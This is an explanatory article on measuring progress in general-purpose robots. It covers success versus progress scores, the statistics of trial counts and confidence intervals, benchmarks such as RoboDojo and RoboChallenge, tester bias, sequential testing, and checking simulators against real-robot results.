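# Measuring Progress in General-Purpose Robots: Tests, Scaling Studies and Staged Deployment

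## What is measured when a robot is called general-purpose

A general-purpose robot is one that can carry out many different physical tasks in places that nobody prepared for it. Its body may be a humanoid, a pair of arms on a wheeled base or a single arm bolted to a bench, but its generality comes mostly from its software. No robot fully fits this description yet, so companies and laboratories publish evidence of partial progress, such as a success rate over ten attempts, a leaderboard rank or the number of towels folded in a working laundry. These figures measure different things, so comparing them requires a few definitions.

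### The basic terms

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tests a neural network, also called π0, that the company Physical Intelligence built to control many kinds of robot. In one test, called bussing, a robot clears a table by putting dishes and cutlery into one bin and rubbish into another. In the harder version, forks lie on top of the rubbish, objects block one another, and some of the items never appeared in the training data.

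The *policy* is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions. π0 takes in two or three camera images, a written command and the current angles of the robot's joints, and outputs the next 50 small movements, at up to 50 per second. The *embodiment* is the body that the policy controls, including its arms, hands, legs and cameras. A single π0 network controls seven different robot set-ups. It uses 18 numbers for every robot, enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that slides up and down. For smaller robots, the unused numbers are set to zero.

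Much of the training data comes from *teleoperation*, in which a human controls the robot remotely. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the policy learns from those demonstrations. People also use teleoperation to set a human baseline and to rescue a robot that gets stuck at work. A video of a teleoperated robot can mislead viewers about the policy, because it shows only what the robot's body can do. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, mention a home robot whose plant-watering demonstration did not appear to be autonomous.

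The *control interface* is the way a model connects to the robot. The model can set motor forces directly. At a higher level, it might specify how far the gripper should move and leave ordinary control software to calculate the joint movements, or it might only send instructions ("pick up the napkin") to a policy already trained in the skill. The choice of interface affects the score a great deal. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what AI models can do, found that the same general models handled objects far better through a trained policy than by direct control.

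A *trial* is one attempt at one task from a set starting state; papers also call it a rollout or an episode. In their π0 tests, Black and colleagues ran ten trials per task for each method they compared. The *success rate* is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task, which in these tests meant fully clearing the table. A *progress score* gives partial credit, and in these tests it was the share of objects that ended up in the correct bin.

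A robot's average progress score can be much higher than its success rate. If a task involves twelve objects and the robot handles each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, its average progress score is 95%. Its success rate, the chance of handling all twelve correctly, is 0.95^12, or about 54%. With thirty objects, the success rate drops to about 21%. Black and colleagues report that π0 earned more than half of the maximum score on every one of their hardest tasks. This is a progress score, so the robot may have finished the job less than half the time.

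### Six quantities inside "capability"

When people call a robot capable, they are combining at least six quantities, and even a clean success rate measures only one of them.

*Range* is the number of different tasks a robot can do. This number depends on how a task is defined. The π0 training data contained 68 tasks, and bussing counted as one of them even though it involves cups, plates and wrappers. Black and colleagues point out that earlier work usually counted each pairing of a verb and a noun as a task, so picking up a cup and picking up a plate were two. A robot with 200 tasks on one laboratory's list may therefore do less than a robot with 68 on another's.

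*Generalisation* is performance on objects, places, instructions or tasks that were absent from training. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) calls its measurement "the Wild West of modern robotics", because each group tests its own kind of generalisation in its own setting, and sorts generalisation into visual, semantic and behavioural forms. On the lunch table, a new tablecloth would be a visual change, an instruction to clear away only the glass items would be a semantic one, and a plate wedged so that the gripper has to approach from the side would require new behaviour. A policy can handle one kind of change and fail at another. Rivière and Denain call generalisation "transfer". They regard it as the main bottleneck in robotics and advise readers to assume none unless a test explicitly shows it.

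*Reliability* is how consistently the robot succeeds at a task it can do. It can vary within what sounds like a single skill. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans.

*Speed* usually means speed relative to a person. Rivière and Denain say typical robots are three to ten times slower. Working longer hours makes up for some of the difference. In a 20-hour day, a robot at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, close to a normal shift, while one at a tenth of human speed does two.

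*Cost per task* includes the cost of the machine, its maintenance, its computing and the people who supervise it. Robots can do well on range and still do badly on cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. The first figure is a share of physical tasks and the second a share of all job tasks, but using the same base for both would not close the gap.

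*Freedom from human help* is the easiest quantity to hide in a demonstration. An *intervention* is any moment when a human has to help, correct or restart a working robot. The company Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Clean floors at the end of each day would not show how much of the work the robots did on their own, because that depends on how often a person took over.

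Improving one of these quantities can also worsen another. A slower policy may drop fewer glasses, and having a remote operator on call raises both the completion rate and the wage bill. Publishers of rankings have begun to report some of these quantities separately. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), for example, combines test results into an index of relative ability but treats speed and cost under separate headings.

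### Two invented robots

A hypothetical robot, Robot A, attempts 40 household tasks, including folding towels, in homes it was not trained in, and it completes each task in 60% of trials. Robot B, also hypothetical, can only fold towels at one bench in one laundry, and it succeeds 99.5% of the time.

A laundry with 1,000 towels a day would get about 5 bad folds from Robot B and 400 from Robot A, but a household would find Robot B nearly useless. Averaging over the 40 tasks always gives each robot a single score, but the ranking depends on how much each task counts, which varies by customer. If all tasks count equally, Robot A scores 60% and Robot B about 2.5%. As the weight on towels grows, Robot A stays at 60% and Robot B's score rises, passing Robot A's once towels carry a little over 60% of the total weight.

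Real systems show the same split. DYNA Robotics ran a folding robot for 24 hours without human intervention. According to Rivière and Denain's survey, it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a successor of π0, tidied bedrooms and made beds in homes that were not in its training data, but often failed on the first try. Which of the two is further along depends on what the robot is for. The popular idea of a "ChatGPT moment", a single event at which general-purpose robots arrive, seems to depend on all these quantities reaching a useful level at about the same time.

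### Why most factory robots do not count

The best robots in the world have been in car plants for decades, if we judge them by reliability, speed and cost alone. An industrial arm that welds the same joint on one car frame after another repeats a motion that an engineer programmed in advance. This works because the factory delivers every frame to the same spot. If a frame were a hand's width out of place, a purely scripted arm would miss the joint.

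Such a machine has almost no range and no generalisation to measure, so its record is little evidence of progress toward general-purpose robots. Rivière and Denain therefore leave out scripted and teleoperated machines, which include the large majority of industrial robots now in use. This excludes some warehouse robots but not others. Amazon's Vulcan is an arm that picks and stows goods as different as books and bags of sweets. It adjusts its grip to each item and calls a human when it cannot handle one. It does one job in a space built around it, but it is included because it perceives and decides.

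### From planners to policies, 2022 to 2026

General policies grew out of language models, which have been given more direct control of the robot's motors at each step. In April 2022, researchers at Google presented SayCan, which used a language model only for planning (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*). Their kitchen robot had a set of short trained skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the language model estimated the probability that it was a sensible next step for the user's request, and a separately trained function estimated the probability that it would work from where the robot then stood. The system multiplied the two probabilities, ran the skill with the highest product, added it to the plan and repeated the process until the best next step was "done".

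This division let Ahn and colleagues score planning and execution separately, on 101 instructions with three human raters. In a mock kitchen, the plan was right 84% of the time and the robot carried out the request 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, planning was nearly as accurate, at 81%, but execution fell to 60%. The gap was wider in a small extra test with drawers, where the plans for all 21 requests were correct but the robot completed only a third of them.

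A year later, Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed the division. Brohan and colleagues took models already trained on web images and text and trained them further on robot demonstrations. Each movement in the demonstrations was written as a string of eight whole numbers, so the network could process movements as text: one number signaled the end of the task, six gave the shift and rotation of the gripper, and one set how far it should open. They named this type of system a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA.

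Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did no better than its predecessor RT-1 on familiar tasks, but it succeeded roughly twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. It could move a can to a picture of a heart, although no robot demonstration had involved this. Training on web data added no physical skills beyond those in the robot data. The largest version issued only one to three commands per second, too few for delicate work.

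π0 addressed the problems of speed and dexterity. Black and colleagues attached a smaller module to a vision-language model and trained it to produce smooth movement directly, by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps into a sequence of actions. They trained the whole on some 10,000 hours of robot data, then trained it again on selected demonstrations for the harder jobs, from about 5 hours of them for the simplest to 100 or more for the most complex. The result could fold laundry from a crumpled heap or assemble a cardboard box, in runs of 5 to 20 minutes. Its successors widened the settings. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from around 104 homes and tested it in others, and π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

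GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, offers another route. It was not built as a robot policy, but within weeks people were using it as one to control robot arms. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra specifies the exact positions the gripper should reach, whereas earlier general models gave instructions for a robotics model to carry out. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra receives the instruction, images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the state of the arms. It then sends one to three seconds of movement, looks again and plans the next piece. It reasons well about the scene but is weaker at carrying out the movements, and it stops for seconds at a time to think.

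### The kinds of evidence

Testing any of these systems is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that a robot test needs either large-scale simulation or real hardware, and that on hardware someone has to put everything back after each attempt. Partly for that reason, no single method covers all six quantities, and researchers and companies use several, each suited to a different question.

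| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Trials on real robots | How often does this policy clear this table, on this robot, in this room? |
| Simulation | How does the policy fare over thousands of varied tables that nobody could afford to lay? |
| Ratings and combined indices | Which of two policies does better, and by how much has the best one improved? |
| Scaling studies | Does more data, computation or model size bring a predictable gain? |
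| Competitions and challenge tasks | Can any robot do this particular difficult thing at all? |
| Operating records | How long does a robot work between interventions, at what speed and cost? |
| Staged deployment | Has the robot earned a wider or less supervised setting? |

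## Tests on real robots and how many trials they need

The most direct way to measure a policy is to put it on a robot, lay out the objects and count how often it finishes the task. Each attempt takes about a minute of someone's time, so researchers often stop after ten or twenty, which is usually too few for the comparison they want to make. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the method and the difficulty. It presents a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Its developers, from more than a dozen universities, released it in July 2026 with results for every real-robot task, repeat runs and a human baseline.

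### How RoboDojo works

The simulated part of RoboDojo has 42 tasks for a pair of ARX X5 arms, in five groups that the developers call dimensions:

- *Generalisation* (12 tasks). The robot does a familiar job, but half the trials change the background, lighting and objects and add up to 25 pieces of clutter.
- *Memory* (6 tasks). The robot needs information that is no longer in view. In one task an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot must later pick out a matching one.
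- *Long-horizon* (8 tasks). The job is a chain of dependent steps, such as sorting several objects into their places.
- *Precision* (8 tasks). A small error ruins the attempt, as when the robot pushes tubes into narrow holes.
- *Open* (8 tasks). The task is new, although the training data contain the skills it needs.

Developers get 100 training demonstrations for each task except the Open tasks, which have none. The overall result is the average of the five dimensions, so the 12 generalisation tasks together count no more than the 6 memory tasks.

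The real-robot part has 18 tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots (the ARX X5, the Piper and the Piper X). The tasks include stacking bowls, plugging in a charger, hanging mugs and capping a pen. Each policy gets ten trials per task. The real tasks do not match the simulated ones, so the difference between a policy's simulated and real results does not measure how much performance it loses in moving from simulation to reality.

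Much of the engineering is meant to make every trial start the same way. The robot works inside a frame with black curtains and fixed lamps, and rigid mounts hold the arms and the head camera in place. Before each trial, a screen shows a transparent picture of the planned scene over the live camera view, and the evaluator moves the objects until the two match. Arranging five objects this way takes 14 seconds on average. The full set of 180 trials took 202 minutes with π0.5, or about 67 seconds per trial including the reset. Three raters then score each video without knowing which policy it shows.

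Chen and colleagues publish the starting layouts so that others can repeat the test, but this also lets developers tune a policy to those layouts. Official evaluations therefore include hidden layouts, and the organisers reject any entry whose success rate on them differs significantly from its public result. With only a small hidden set, this check would detect only heavy tuning, for the statistical reasons below. Developers who want a verified place on the leaderboard must also release the trained model and its code.

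### The July 2026 results

In simulation, the best of 30 policies, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, averaged 8.8% success. Three expert teleoperators, using virtual-reality controllers under the same time limits, averaged 76%. On the Open tasks, humans succeeded in 80% of trials, while no policy reached 2%. Changing the scene also lowered scores sharply. On the generalisation tasks, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's progress score fell from 22 out of 100 in ordinary scenes to 1.6 in altered ones. The score for Spatial Forcing, a variant of π0.5 with explicit 3D spatial grounding, fell from 21 to 7.

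Ten policies also ran on the real robots. π0.5 came first, succeeding in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%). The leaderboard dates from 3 July, two months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't cover the general language models that people have since connected to robots. The table lists five of the ten policies, with a 95% interval for each real-robot result.

| Controller | Real successes in 180 trials | Real success rate | 95% interval | Success rate in simulation |
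|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 23 | 12.8% | 8.7–18.4% | 6.9% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 13 | 7.2% | 4.3–12.0% | 1.1% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 8 | 4.4% | 2.3–8.5% | 3.0% |
| π0 | 3 | 1.7% | 0.6–4.8% | 1.5% |
| DM0 | 0 | 0% | 0–2.1% | under 0.1% |
| Expert human teleoperators | – | 100% | – | 76.0% |

Human operators scored 100% on every task on the real robots. Each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training demonstrations, so their score doesn't indicate how well an ordinary person would do. It does show that the arms and grippers can do all 18 tasks, so the failures come from the policies.

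Most policies completed part of a task and then failed. π0.5's average progress score was 22.9, nearly twice its success rate, and on one task, filling a pen holder, it scored 28 without completing any trial. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to poor alignment, trouble with contact, badly timed transitions between steps and an inability to recover from small mistakes. In a simulated key task, many policies failed to pass the key from one hand to the other and then made the insertion movements anyway. On the real robots, the evaluators also saw arms jitter, oscillate and repeat movements that achieved nothing. DM0 was erratic enough to need close watching. Such instability can make a real arm hit the table or itself, while in simulation it only lowers the score.

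The benchmark's simulated and real-robot tests rank some policies very differently. InternVLA-A1 was 17th of 30 in simulation but second of ten on real robots. However, the real-robot result rests on 13 successes, which may be too few to support a reliable ranking.

### How certain is 12.8%?

A success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate. If a policy's true success rate is p and the n trials are independent, the observed rate p̂ typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), its standard deviation. The *Wilson interval* consists of every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

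(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

About 95% of intervals built this way contain the true rate. For π0.5, p̂ is 23/180 and the interval runs from roughly 9% to 18%. For InternVLA-A1, it runs from 4% to 12%. The intervals overlap, so a true rate of 10% or 11% would fit either record.

With ten trials the intervals are far wider. A table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists them for every possible result. If a robot fails all ten trials, the interval for its true success rate runs from 0% up to 28%, and if it succeeds in all ten, the interval runs from 72% to 100%. Ten trials per task is still common, as in the π0 tests and RoboDojo's tests on real robots.

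The formula treats the 180 trials as independent, but they consist of ten trials on each of 18 tasks. A policy that can stack bowls will probably stack them again on the next try, so the tenth bowl trial adds less information than the first trial of a different task. π0.5 had 11 of its 23 successes on two Piper tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright, and none on seven other tasks.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. In π0.5's results ρ is about 0.18, so the factor is about 2.6, and the 180 trials carry as much information as roughly 70 independent ones. An interval based on the spread among the 18 task results runs from about 4% to 21%, almost twice as wide as the Wilson interval.

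This wider interval is the right one for predicting how π0.5 would do on other similar tasks. The same care is needed when trials are grouped in other ways, such as by object or by run. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that the number of different objects matters, not the number of attempts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) tests robots on long factory runs in which each job starts from the state the last one left, and recommends either counting a whole run as one observation or modelling the dependence between jobs.

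A narrower claim, about these 18 tasks only, is better supported. Chen and colleagues repeated the whole real-robot test three times for three policies, and the overall success rates had a standard deviation of only 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. Success rates on single tasks varied much more. On the task of storing something in a safe, π0.5's success rate had a standard deviation of 23 points. The overall figure is therefore fairly repeatable in this set-up, but the individual task results are very weak evidence.

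Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare two policies, because the intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is real. In a standard test on the totals, 23 against 13, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Both policies faced the same tasks, so they can also be compared task by task. π0.5 did better on nine tasks and worse on one, and the two tied on eight. If neither policy were better, a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. Pairing the results removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks, and it makes π0.5's lead look more solid than the overlapping intervals suggest. However, Chen and colleagues trained each policy only once per robot, so the lead is for those particular trained networks,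 and a second training run might come out better or worse.

**How many trials are enough?** *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, gives a useful rule of thumb. Near a 50% success rate, ten trials measure the rate to within about 30 points either way and a hundred to within about 10. Telling two policies apart takes more, because both estimates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% level, each policy needs about

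n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. For 60% against 70% this gives 353. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the number at 356 using a slightly different version of the formula. At RoboDojo's pace, testing both policies would take about 13 hours for a single task. Halving the gap to five points would roughly quadruple the time.

### Showing that failures are rare

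Someone who wants to put a robot to work may care less about whether it succeeds 60% or 70% of the time than about whether it almost never fails. Suppose a robot completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)^n. The largest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

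(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore probably below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

A hundred trials without a failure thus show only that the robot fails less than 3% of the time. In a laundry that handles 1,000 towels a day, that would still allow up to 30 bad folds a day. Showing a failure rate below 0.1%, or one bad fold a day, takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is about 56 hours of testing at RoboDojo's pace. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700. The approximation is rough for short runs, and some papers use a stricter convention that allows 2.5% for error on each side. *Physical AI* reports that, under this convention, 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the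 true success rate is above 83.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the robot will meet at work. DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, which means it failed about five times. If the trials were independent, its failure rate would be between about 0.25% and 1.4%. But all the napkins came from one 24-hour run, so the run gives little evidence about performance with a different machine, a worn gripper or a new batch of linen, and folding more napkins on the same bench would not help.

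### Bias from the people running the test

A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for the effect of who sets out the objects. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, measured this effect while building an online robot-testing service. They had three groups of people run trials on two tasks, each with its own trained policy. Experienced testers had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to set up similar scenes. Newcomers had only read the instructions. The third group were the policies' developers, who wanted a good result.

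The developers got higher success rates than the newcomers. They noticed where the robot had succeeded and kept placing the object near those spots, though the placements looked random. Yakefu and colleagues call this the "sweet-spot effect". The newcomers' results were unstable because they did not know how widely to vary the positions and sometimes chose good or bad spots by accident. More trials would not have removed either problem.

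RoboChallenge's remedy, which RoboDojo also uses, is to overlay a reference image on the camera view. Policies can learn a fixed set of positions, which is why RoboDojo has hidden layouts. Yakefu and colleagues also propose a procedure for head-to-head comparisons. The tester arranges the scene, then watches the system run a randomly chosen policy without knowing which one it is. A tester who favours one policy therefore can't give it the easy scenes. The absolute success rate may still drift with the lighting or the tester's habits, but the drift affects all the policies alike.

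In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) tested whether it helps to train a policy on many tasks before specialising it in one. The team trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks. It then trained these policies further on single tasks and compared them with policies trained only on the single task.

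The comparison used 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. In simulation, it used 200 trials for each combination. The operators did not know which policy was running, and the policies alternated in random order from the same starting positions. The team also aimed for tasks with a success rate of around 50%, because a task that every policy fails or every policy completes cannot show which policy is better. Many RoboDojo tasks currently have this weakness. Even the leading policy never succeeded on seven of the 18 real tasks.

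On tasks that were part of the broad training, the specialised policies beat the single-task ones when results were combined across tasks, in both ordinary and altered conditions. On individual tasks, the difference was statistically significant in ordinary conditions for two of three real tasks and 3 of 16 simulated ones. In altered conditions it was significant for two of five real tasks and 10 of 16 simulated ones, which suggests that broad training mainly makes a policy more robust. The tests may have missed differences on the other real tasks, because 50 trials per policy give an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 28 percentage points or more.

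Large samples also revealed faults that a success rate alone would not explain. On one simulated task the specialised policy did unusually badly, and recordings showed that the robot never moved from its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. After finishing the evaluation, the TRI LBM Team found a mistake in how it had scaled the training data, which may have worsened the performance of the broadly trained policies before they were specialised.

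### Keeping tests alike across sites

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare even when each laboratory is careful. RoboChallenge gets around this by keeping all the robots in one place and letting developers use them over the internet. It has ten robots of four types. Developers run their policy on their own computers, receive camera images from the robot and send back movement commands. Everyone therefore gets the same robots, objects and staff, but the organisers cannot check what is sending the commands, which could in principle be a different model for each task or even a person.

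In October 2025, π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of trials on RoboChallenge's first 30 tasks, after separate training for each task. Nine months later, it scored 12.8% on RoboDojo's real-robot tasks. The tasks, robots and training all differed between the two benchmarks, and the policy itself had not become worse, so neither number means much unless the benchmark is named.

*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends laboratories standard sets of objects to use with any robot they like. One set contains steel pegs in five shapes and a transparent board with holes that leave a gap of between 0.02 and 3 millimetres. The main danger when laboratories run their own tests is that they submit only their best attempts, so the software registers each trial with a central server as soon as it starts and limits the number of trials. The server issues a random code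 that must be visible in the video. While the robot works, the server also requests a digital fingerprint of the current video frame at random moments, which would expose any later editing. A central committee scores the recordings.

Since each laboratory uses its own robot, a ManipulationNet result describes a whole system of hardware and software. A better gripper could raise it as much as a better policy could. *RoboColosseum* (2026), published in November, runs its tests at several sites but fixes the robot models and the format of each policy's inputs and outputs. It covers four robot bodies and eight AI systems. The fixed setup makes the policies easier to compare but excludes any laboratory with a different robot.

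### Getting more from each trial

**Stopping early.** When one policy is much better than another, the difference shows long before the fiftieth trial. But with ordinary statistical tests, stopping as soon as the result looks clear raises the chance of a false alarm. If two policies are equally good and a researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of trials, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Adding trials to an inconclusive experiment and testing again also raises the chance of a false alarm.

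*Sequential tests* allow for these repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute and Princeton, introduces one called STEP. The researcher chooses the maximum number of trials and an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%. STEP spreads this rate evenly over the possible stopping points. Before the experiment begins, it calculates which running totals of successes are lopsided enough to justify stopping at each point, while keeping the risk of a false alarm within the share allotted up to then.

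In a towel-folding test, Snyder and colleagues compared an early version of a policy, which succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, with a later one, which succeeded in 92% of 50. STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of trials set in advance. In a test of wiping up a spill, the same policy succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and 8 to 13 trials were enough to detect the difference. Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to compare. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of trials could not be separated after 100 trials each. By the formula above, detecting a gap of that size takes about 490 trials of each policy.

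STEP only counts successes and failures. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to more detailed measures such as progress scores, which can settle a comparison with fewer trials when both policies rarely finish the task. Both methods need adjustment when trials depend on one another, as they do in a long factory run.

**Choosing the conditions.** Another way to reduce the number of trials is to choose each one for the information it can provide. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested this with π0 on a single arm and three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position over an 11-by-11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions. They tried every combination the arm could reach, which took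 804 trials for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the pot, or 2,331 in all.

The researchers used the full map to check how well a smaller test would have reconstructed it. Their method starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the score for every untried combination and the uncertainty of each prediction. It uses that uncertainty to choose the next trial, updates the model with the result and repeats. With a limit of 100 trials, the method typically reached random testing's best accuracy 20 to 40 trials sooner.

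Liao and colleagues obtained this saving by replaying recorded results, with one trial per combination, assuming that the policy behaves the same way each time. Unlike random testing, the method deliberately favours uncertain conditions, so the plain success rate over the chosen trials is a biased estimate, and testers have to rely on the model's predictions for the whole map instead.

The map also shows where a policy fails. Object position mattered most in these tests and table height least, although the ranking partly reflects how much the researchers varied each one. Table height still had an effect that an overall average would have hidden. The policy did much worse with the table raised by one inch than by three, even though it had trained on equal numbers of demonstrations at each height.

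## Simulated benchmarks and why they saturate

Liao and colleagues needed 2,331 trials on a real arm to measure how one policy performs when the object, the table and the cameras move. A physics simulator calculates how the robot and the objects move and draws what the cameras would see, so nobody has to put anything back between trials. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) ran 12,000 simulated trials on each of two versions of a policy. At RoboDojo's pace of 67 seconds per trial, each set would take about 223 hours on a real robot.

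Simulated trials are also easier to compare. The simulator can restore exactly the same starting state for every policy and change only the lighting or the camera angle. It also tracks each object's position, so no human has to judge the result. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimplerEnv, a set of test scenes that runs on one consumer graphics card about seven times faster than real-world testing.

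Simulators simplify physics, especially contact. Li and colleagues guessed each object's friction from its material because measuring it is slow. *RoboLab* covers only rigid objects on a table, leaving out cloth, cables and bags, and acknowledges that tasks needing precise force control are underrepresented.

Simulated sensors, unlike real ones, have no noise unless someone adds it. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) adds it at three levels of severity. As errors in the gripper's reported position grew, the success rate of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy fell from 59.5% to 33.5% and then 16.5%.

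Simulated benchmarks can easily leave out delay, because a simulator can be paused while the model plans, whereas a real conveyor belt would keep moving. When the company X Square Robot tested GPT-6 Astra on its own benchmark, the model took more than 30 seconds to plan each set of movements, according to *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), and the simulation was paused during that time.

### Checking a simulator against reality

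A policy trained on real robots can fail in simulation because the simulated arm moves differently or the scene looks wrong. In an early version of SimplerEnv, the simulated arm strayed from the real arm's path and missed a drinks can. Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the two paths matched. They also put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. Recolouring the arm alone raised the success rate of one policy, Octo-Base, from zero to 29.3%.

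To test whether such corrections are good enough, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on real robots and compare the results. A simulator is useful for choosing between policies if the one that does better in simulation also does better in reality, even if the success rates differ.

Suppose a team has four policies and two candidate simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
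|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| *Pearson correlation with real results* | | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| *Spearman correlation with real results* | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *Mean maximum rank violation* | | 0.025 | 0.15 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit. The Spearman correlation does the same for the ranks. Each simulator swaps one pair of neighbours in the ranking, so both get a Spearman correlation of 0.80. Simulator 1 puts C above B, which does little harm because the two are almost equal in reality. Simulator 2 puts B above A, so a team that trusted it would choose B, whose real success rate is 30 percentage points lower.

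Li and colleagues proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) to capture this difference. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation is the gap between their real success rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. If the order is right, it is zero. MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages over the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

This gives (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/4 = 0.025 for Simulator 1 and (0.30 + 0.30 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.15 for Simulator 2. The Pearson correlation also separates the two simulators here, but it becomes unstable when all the policies have similar real success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses all three measures.

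On three groups of tasks with a Google robot, SimplerEnv had an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 with real results and an MMRV of 0.056. A common shortcut, ranking policies by how well they predict the movements in recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.31. But the comparison covered only six policies, and three of them were versions of RT-1 saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. This made the policies easier to rank, because it is easier to tell a barely trained policy from a finished one than to tell finished policies apart.

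RoboLab, published in April 2026, has 120 tasks and tests policies trained only on data from real robots. Four policies' success rates on it put them in the same order as their ratings on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. The Spearman correlation was therefore 1.00, although the Pearson correlation was only 0.68. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The policies were also ranked from newest to oldest, an order that many other tests might well have produced.

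X2Real, which X Square Robot released in September 2026, has a reported correlation of 0.84 between progress scores in simulation and in reality. For success rates, the correlation was 0.74. The company ran a single policy on eight tasks in both settings and correlated the results across tasks. This suggests that tasks which are hard in reality tend to be hard in the simulator, but it doesn't show whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly.

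The recordings show why the match was imperfect. On five simpler tasks, real and simulated success rates agreed closely (correlation 0.96), but the robot could reach the same result through different behaviour. It put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80% of simulated ones, but in simulation it typically needed about ten attempts to pick the spoon up. Retrying did not help on precise tasks. The robot placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones, where a failed first attempt could fold the legs of the glasses and leave the policy in a situation not covered by its training.

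Some researchers replace the physics simulator with a learned *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's actions. X Square Robot used a physics simulator because it wanted to read the state of every object directly and check success by fixed rules. A world model that outputs only images does not provide those object states.

### How LIBERO filled up

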